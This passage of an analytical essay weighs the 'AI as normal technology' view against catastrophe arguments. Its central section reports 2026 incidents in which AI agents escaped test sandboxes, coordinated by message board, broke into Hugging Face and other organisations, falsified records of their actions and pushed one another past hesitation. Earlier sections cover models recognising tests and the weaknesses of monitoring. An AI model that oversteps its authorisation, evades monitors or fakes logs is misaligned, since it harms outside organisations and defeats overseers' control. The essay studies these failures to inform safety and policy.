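Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, give some evidence about more ordinary use. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described extreme actions as rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, but said the model was sometimes too eager when working with code and computers, and took risky actions without asking permission. Both cards are a developer's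 assessments of its own products, and both predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The cards describe systems that overstep to finish a job, and give little sign of a long-term plan to gain power.

Low rates of misbehaviour in tests are less reassuring if models can detect that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that special training had greatly reduced hidden rule-breaking. The training also made models more likely to recognise a test, which may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic found the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose output sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

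## Whether power must first be handed over by people and institutions

According to premise 4 of the catastrophe argument, a capable enough AI system would eventually gain real power whether or not people wanted it to. For example, it would find a way into a bank account that it initially had no way to reach. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI systems get power mainly through people's decisions about how to deploy them. If they are right, people can stay in control of very capable systems even if nobody can guarantee what aims those systems have.

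### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. They expect AI to become far more advanced, and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Humans today are biologically almost the same as their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think debates about AI should focus on power rather than intelligence.

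On this account, humans could lose control in two steps. Growing capability first gives AI systems great power, and the systems then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from gaining so much power.

This makes sense for many abilities. An AI lawyer, however brilliant, can't bind a company to a contract until someone authorises it to sign. But some abilities consist of getting access without permission. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* quotes Senator Mark Warner, who told a Senate committee in June 2026 that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Experts later qualified this account. Presumably someone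 set Mythos the task, but nobody had to give it the passwords. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

An AI could also gain power through persuasion, without being officially granted it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because humans are already close to the limit. They predict the same for forecasting elections and other political events. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Professional pundits in 1980 had not reached the limit of forecasting, for example, since researchers later found much better forecasters and better ways to combine their predictions.

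The reply shows that the limit could be higher, but not how much higher. The words "against their own interests" in the prediction may matter more for premise 4. An accountant who gives an agent the bank login so he can go home earlier is acting in his own interest, as he sees it. A system could gain a great deal of authority this way without being unusually persuasive.

### How an invention spreads

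Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades. They base this on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, professions and governments. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, gives an example for each stage:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
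3. Early adopters try the products. Individuals use AI to make simple apps, for instance.
4. People and organisations adapt. Software might become extremely personalised, for example.

Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last. The main historical example in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

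Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption can be slower still. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require caution.

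A factory needed new machines and perhaps a new building to use electricity, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can have access to a product without using it much. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. The survey is old by the standards of AI, but it illustrates why the number of users can be a misleading measure of how much people use AI.

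Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their view several times. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also suggested that people who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it, since it doesn't depend on how good the next model is. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's excellent test scores don't refute it. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that "normal" is the wrong word if they expect something close to AGI within a few decades. That is a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't address the argument about control.

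The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about the economy, noting that American growth was average and unemployment below 5%, but not about the dangers of AI. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that these are separate arguments. The slow spread of AI through organisations explains why jobs change slowly. It doesn't protect against attackers, who can do harm without reorganising a company. Whether AI makes attacks more successful depends on how much it helps attackers compared with defenders.

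They were writing about human attackers, but the same would apply to an AI system that pursued its own aims. Slow diffusion limits the power such a system could gain through ordinary employment, but not what it could gain by breaking into computers.

### Supervising AI systems

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, and in a similar shift, many factory workers now monitor machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in charge largely out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes.

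They don't think a person should approve every action. Approval is so slow that it either becomes a formality or puts the company at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. They prefer methods that engineers already use to control complex systems. Software can stop automatically when losses pass a threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. The "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in prices to which automated trading may have contributed, led to new halts of this kind. Designers can also make actions reversible. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs, so an agent that summarises invoices can't send money.

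The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, but doubts they would contain a superintelligence. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that some parts of the system are trustworthy. Intelligence agencies can't assume this, so in addition to having excellent computer security, they investigate whether their own employees are working for another country. The AI Futures Project thinks the equivalent for AI is making sure the system doesn't want to harm us.

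Much of the disagreement is about how far a machine can surpass a person who also has machines. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They make an exception for chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they think few real tasks are like chess. If they are wrong about that, the supervisor of a superhuman system would be unable to improve on its proposals and could do little more than approve them.

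Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that dangerous systems would fail long before anyone trusted them with much authority. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had told it to fetch some quickly would soon be redesigned. This is a strong argument against the over-literal machine of Bostrom's example, but a weak one against a system that behaves well until it has more authority, because such a system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better AI will also help to detect. They may be right, but control would then depend on detecting bad aims, which their approach was supposed to make less necessary.

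### Electricity, repairs and water pipes

AI systems also depend on people for physical work. If 5% of the 100,000 processors behind GPT-6 Astra failed each year, someone would have to replace about 14 a day. Other people run the power stations, make the chips and maintain the chip factories. A system that killed everyone before it had robots to do this work would soon stop running.

AI's dependence on human labour is a very good argument against sudden extinction in the near future, but a poor one against loss of control. Dictators also depend on other people's labour, and they stay in power because enough people obey out of fear, loyalty or a need for wages. An AI system with money could pay technicians, who might not know whom they were working for. The need for human labour would also shrink as robots improved. The AI Futures Project accepts that factories present greater barriers than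 offices, but doesn't consider them insurmountable.

*Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, argued more broadly in October 2025 that physical and political limits, rather than a shortage of intelligence, hold back economic growth today. Growth depends on making physical objects, which requires land, energy and long trial and error. An economy growing 10% a year would be about 117 times larger after fifty years, and Fukuyama thinks China, America and Europe would run out of almost everything well before then. He may underestimate how much growth can come from using materials better, but even a very intelligent machine would have to deal with shortages.

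Fukuyama's best example is clean water. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that AGI could soon provide it to poor cities. Fukuyama replied that we already know how to build a water system, but residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. He wrote that a superintelligent machine could understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

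Fukuyama changed his mind in September 2026, but his earlier argument is worth answering because the political obstacles he described are real. They make it hard for an AI to improve a city, but they do little to stop one from damaging it. Suppose a water project needs the consent of five groups, each with an independent 70% chance of agreeing. The project goes ahead only 17% of the time. If an attacker who wants to shut off the water has five possible ways into the control system, each with an independent 30% chance of working, at least one works 83% of the time.

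Politics offers ways to gain power as well as obstacles to using it. The armed gangs in Fukuyama's example have power without being especially intelligent, and anyone with enough money could hire them. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could influence officials to remove bureaucratic obstacles. Nobody knows how well that would work. Fukuyama is probably right that knowing the best plan is rarely enough, but he concludes too quickly from this that a machine would be helpless.

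### Adoption by the least cautious

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also dispute that AI will spread slowly. In a mid-2025 reply, they argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital might spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. One study found that 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Alexander, himself a doctor, says this matches his experience. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

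These figures show how quickly people can adopt AI without an official decision, but not how much authority they give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still signs the prescription. But advice can gradually turn into control. If the doctor follows the chatbot's advice 99 times out of 100 and has stopped checking the reasons for it, the signature is much less of a check on the chatbot than it used to be.

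The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. In a survey of American government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers, a step that *AI 2027* had forecast for late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and follows different rules, which is a serious limitation for an argument about power.

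Competition can also discourage caution, since a company that checks everything its agents do may lose business to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that carelessness also hurts companies, and point to self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence to operate and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that customers and regulators were slow to punish social media companies, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

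How well the market works also depends on how often carelessness leads to disaster. If a reckless company has a 30% chance of ruin each year, it has only a 17% chance of surviving for five years, and its rivals soon learn to be careful. If the chance is 2% a year, it has an 82% chance of surviving for ten years, by which time its rivals may have copied it or gone out of business. Markets therefore punish frequent accidents but do little to prevent rare disasters, especially ones that also harm people outside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill such gaps, which requires regulators to notice them first.

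### From drafting payments to approving them

People can also hand over a lot of authority without deciding to. For example, a company that employs five clerks to process the 10,000 invoices it pays each month might buy an AI agent to help. Each row of the table is a human choice that is reasonable by itself.

| Month | Choice | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent drafts payments, and a clerk approves each one | Finance director | It saves typing |
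| 4 | The agent approves payments under $500 to known suppliers | Accounts manager | Clerks have corrected only one draft in 200 |
| 6 | The agent gets its own login at the bank | IT department | Clerks spend an hour a day copying payments across |
| 9 | The limit rises to $10,000 for the holidays, and nobody lowers it afterwards | Deputy manager | Half the staff are away |
| 12 | The agent can add new suppliers to the list | Purchasing department | New suppliers complain about late payment |
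| 15 | The company doesn't replace three clerks who leave | Finance director | The clerks have little to do |

From month 12, the agent can add any account to the list of suppliers and send it $10,000 without asking anyone. Nobody chose to allow this. The accounts manager's rule was safe because it covered only known suppliers, but then the purchasing department let the agent decide which suppliers counted as known. If the agent were faulty or a fraudster tricked it, twenty such payments would cost the company $200,000 in a day.

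Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that accountants solved this problem long ago. A well-run company never lets the same person add suppliers and approve payments to them, and an auditor would object if an agent did both. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, would also have prevented the problem. The example therefore shows what goes wrong when a company neglects ordinary controls, not that such controls can't work. But the auditor would have to notice that permissions in two departments' software belonged to the same agent, and a company with hundreds of agents would have many more combinations of permissions to check.

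Every choice in the table is also reversible in principle. In month 4, the company could switch the agent off and have its five clerks process the invoices by hand. At five minutes each, the month's 10,000 invoices would take 833 hours, which five people could just about manage. By the end of month 15, the company has two clerks, who together can process about 3,800 invoices a month. The finance director has as much formal authority over the agent as before, but switching it off would now leave more than 6,000 suppliers' bills unpaid each month until the company hired and trained new people.

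Something similar could happen to a government department or an army, where stopping would do more harm than late payments. It could also happen in thousands of organisations that rely on the same model, so that one fault would affect all of them at once. None of this requires a power-seeking AI, but a system with bad aims might already have much of the power it would otherwise need to acquire. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people would have granted the authority, but people can grant it in small steps without deciding to give up control.

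### What the adoption figures measure

Recent figures on AI adoption partly support both sides. Figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and in the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same question in a US Census survey. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in nearly five years, or in a little under three if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Either pace is slow compared with the rise in the models' test scores but fast compared with the electrification of factories.

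Large companies are further ahead. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on profits stayed at 37%. This is much what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, with companies buying the new technology quickly and taking longer to reorganise around it.

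Adoption has been faster inside AI companies. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, or accepted into its main software, in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself and has an interest in a high figure. Even so, so large an increase in about 15 months supports the AI Futures Project's claim that AI companies would not wait for the rest of the economy. By comparison, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share of AI-written code at his company at 30% in 2025.

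An intelligence explosion would begin in these companies, so a slow national average is not very reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would still have to build products and adopt them. This is true for most of AI's benefits and for its effects on jobs, but less so for a model that attacks computers or secretly influences how its developer trains the next model.

None of these figures measures delegated authority, the access, money or decision rights that people deliberately give to an AI system. Writing code is like drafting payments, and the share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how carefully people check it before merging. The Census figure counts a company that uses AI to write advertisements the same as one that lets an agent manage its bank account. A proper test of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis would measure how many agents can spend money or change important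 systems without approval, and how long their owners could manage without them. If adoption rose quickly while few agents had this authority and owners could still manage without them, capability and power would be separate in practice.

### Resilience and limits on who may build advanced systems

The two sides recommend different policies because they fear different things. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on openly released models. To counter fraudulent emails written with AI, for example, they would improve spam filters and browser warnings rather than rely on the model, because a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud. They would screen orders for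 dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons.

They acknowledge that the same policy can help in one future and do harm in the other.

| Policy | If ordinary controls keep working | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger computer security, reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Openly released models | Spreads power and helps defenders | Could release a system that nobody can control |
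| Licences to build advanced AI | Concentrates power in a few companies | Gives governments fewer developers to watch |

Governments can adopt the policies in the first row without settling the argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor hope that both sides will support them. The other two rows require a choice. An openly released model cannot be recalled, which is a good reason to be careful about releasing the most capable models. A government can repeal a licensing law, but concentrated power can also be hard to undo, because companies that benefit from the law will lobby to keep it.

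Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that non-proliferation would work for AI. Limits on nuclear weapons have required a treaty, international inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. They accept some milder measures, such as voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

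They are a little too quick to dismiss physical bottlenecks. The most advanced models need huge numbers of specialised processors, which are much easier to find than an algorithm. But they are right that any limit would weaken over time. If better software cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, training that cost $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years. Limits on who may build advanced systems could therefore delay them, but would be useful mainly if governments used the delay to build defences.

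The two sides also disagree about how to act on uncertain risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk might be zero, and research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out a collision. They would fund research before accepting drastic restrictions. The AI Futures Project replies that many people used similar reasoning in early 2020 to avoid preparing for Covid-19, because nobody had yet proved that it would spread around the world. Waiting for evidence is sensible if the evidence will arrive before the danger does. Astronomers know roughly how long they have before an asteroid could hit, but forecasts for AI differ by decades.

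A weakness of resilience is that somebody has to build it. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, and that the US government is too slow and rigid to handle ordinary policy work well. They expect governments that don't improve to resort to harsher and less effective measures. Their alternative to controlling AI companies thus relies heavily on the institutions that, according to premise 5 of the catastrophe argument, will fail.

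In September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had acted without permission, Kapoor and Narayanan presented their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities (*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). They observed that the AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis of alignment. If AI's power depends on what people hand over, organisations can check how much they have handed over. A bank or a power company could switch its agents off for a day every few months to find out whether it can still operate without them. The drill would also keep enough people in practice to take the work back.

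## What the 2026 incidents show about systems acting without permission

Limits on an agent's authority protect people only if the agent can't get around them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without permission from either company. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. These cases are the best real-world evidence so far on premise 4 of the catastrophe argument, that capable systems can gain power nobody gave them.

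### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each task named one flaw in one program, and an agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

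Many of the tasks were impossible, because no attack through the named flaw could reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on a server that the agents used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

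Within hours, the systems had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. Most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning more about the scoring program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how they got the flags, so they could have submitted them on the first day and received full marks.

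Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified it by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found only three to six cases in about 1,300 transcripts in which an agent even considered alerting a human.

The investigation had serious limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details from the report. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them. This is a reason to be careful with the finer claims about motives, but the break-in isn't in doubt, since both companies confirm it.

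### Who noticed and what harm followed

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack, disclosed it on 16 July and informed law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack a day later. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

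The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and copied private test material to a public page. One agent held a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to on ethical grounds, but kept using other stolen access. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

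Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software server. Security staff repaired it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access on 26 May.

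### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models reached the internet during tests run with an outside supplier and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest case was in April, and that one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. According to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of the three organisations hadn't noticed.

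That headline makes the escape sound more impressive than it was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the internet accessible. It also describes a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where staff had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took actions they hadn't authorised.

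| Case | What people provided | What the models did beyond it | Who reported it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking tasks, reduced safeguards, days of running time, a shared software server | Contacted each other, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Hacking tasks, no cyber safeguards, internet access by mistake | Entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic, after a review |
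| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity tests, no cyber safeguards, internet access on purpose | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet | The institute |

Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, which works out to about one incident per 47,000 runs. However, a model can't break into a real company from a working sandbox, so the relevant rate is the one among runs in which the model could reach the internet. If there were only 300 of those, the rate would be one in a hundred.

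### Preventable failures and access that nobody gave

One reading is that people caused these incidents and could have prevented them. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, let some of them run for days, switched off protections that its customers' models have, and restarted the tests after a warning. Its training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. It also found, in an evaluation it created after the incident, that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these tasks more than a hundredfold.

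This reading fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's power depends mainly on how people deploy it. The evidence for their view is good, though OpenAI's figures probably overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack, so it was testing whether the monitoring could catch an attack whose details it already knew.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when a company runs so many agents. Suppose it launches 20,000, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. On average, about 20 will get out. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one gets out is still 18%, and over ten such experiments it rises to 86%. One agent may be enough to involve many others, because in July a single agent's request for help started the message board that hundreds of others used.

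The other reading is that agents obtained access that nobody meant to give them. OpenAI takes this view of its incident, which it calls a "warning shot". It had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody knew about. Least privilege relies on a program being unable to take more access than people give it. A system that is good at breaking into computers has the access it was given plus whatever it can reach from there.

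Hugging Face's situation is the hardest for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, because the company had given OpenAI's agents nothing, even if OpenAI had arguably given them too much. Some Hugging Face users had carelessly exposed their passwords, as users of every large service do. If every software flaw and leaked password counts as a grant of power, the claim that "people must grant the power first" is true but no longer reassuring.

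The incidents give I. J. Good's successors a real but small example for premise 4. The agents gained access to computers but lost it easily, so they do not resemble a system that can keep power against people who are trying to remove it. Most of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one of the remaining agents mistook the resulting error for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

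The agents' aims also only partly fit the theory of instrumental convergence. METR had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any goal. But the agents showed much less interest in survival. Several ended their own runs, or risked doing so, in experiments that could help only other agents. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead if it would accept "permadeath".

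Holden Karnofsky's scenario, in which many copies of one system coordinate against people, looks more plausible after this. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training agents to work in teams. But the coordination was often poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

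The agents tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests as far as it could tell. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, rarely seemed to take human readers into account, and left their reasoning visible. A system trying to deceive its developers would have been harder to investigate, so the incident doesn't show whether monitoring would work against the treacherous turn that Bostrom described.

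### Persuasion as another route to influence

One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. The agents were less careful about influencing each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

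AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint since revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

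AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. After eight more hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points.

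In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence, even though their firm had collected money for the same charity for years.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This is quite different from a superintelligence finding the perfect words to control someone, but it isn't comforting, since machines will always be able to write faster than people.

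Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The study weakens the reasoning behind this prediction, because humans were clearly not close to the limit of persuasion by text. But it doesn't refute the prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and the most anyone could lose was £1.

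In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

Mass persuasion is limited by people's attention. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so reaching ten million people would take 2.3 million hours of their time. AI can easily do the work of the more than 1,100 human canvassers who would otherwise need a year to hold these conversations, but the ten million people would still have to take part. Paying them the study's rate of about £12 an hour would cost £28 million, for an effect that might shrink to two points by the following year. Regular conversations with a chatbot might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this yet.

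A system seeking power might need to persuade only a few people, such as the engineer who can approve its access. The study provides little evidence about that case because its participants were strangers chatting for pay, with no job to lose and no colleague to consult. An engineer might resist much more, or might trust a familiar assistant more than any stranger.

### Pauses, a shelved release and a voluntary accord

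In response, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run. It also moved staff to security work and extended its monitoring. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, about 11 hours passed between the agents first accessing Hugging Face's files and running code on its servers, so a rule like this could have stopped them in time if anyone had received an alert.

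The improvements didn't last long. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

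These decisions count against the claim that competition always prevents companies from stopping. OpenAI gave up weeks of research and a finished product while its rivals kept working. But it chose when to stop and when to start again, and reviewers were using GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so the product line was delayed by months at most. Whether this shows an institution in control depends on whether the new model passes the test GPT-6.1 failed. Customers have to take OpenAI's word for that unless an outsider can check.

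Governments have done less. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor could still be useful, because METR's investigators could not examine the warnings OpenAI missed in May or the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI had ruled both out of scope.

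The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies. With a public log, both sides could see whether incidents are becoming rarer as safeguards improve, which neither can establish now. But under the accord, an auditor who found the same fault twice could only advise the company to stop.

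## Why informed people disagree

After the attack on Hugging Face, people who had read the same reports disagreed about whether it showed a crisis of alignment or a badly run test. Critics of the catastrophe argument sometimes attribute such disagreements to the other side's motives. They suspect that people who warn of catastrophe are promoting the industry, expressing an ideology or drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes.

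### Hype, ideology and distraction

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. An essay in the British magazine Prospect complained that hardly any journalists asked why the people making the technology should be the authorities on its dangers. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that reporters believe industry insiders who promise either wonders or disasters, but ignore outside critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which treats enthusiasts and doomsayers as alike because both tell the public that AI is immensely powerful.

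El Louadi describes three ways a focus on AI catastrophe could do harm. Governments could devote money and attention to hypothetical systems. The largest companies could escape antitrust and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only ones who can keep AI safe. The public could come to accept present harms as necessary to prevent an apocalypse.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements inspired the race to build AGI, and they trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. Some of this history is accurate. Nick Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Apart from ideology, Gebru and Torres make the engineering point that nobody can properly test a system intended to do everything, because a safety test needs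 a specified use.

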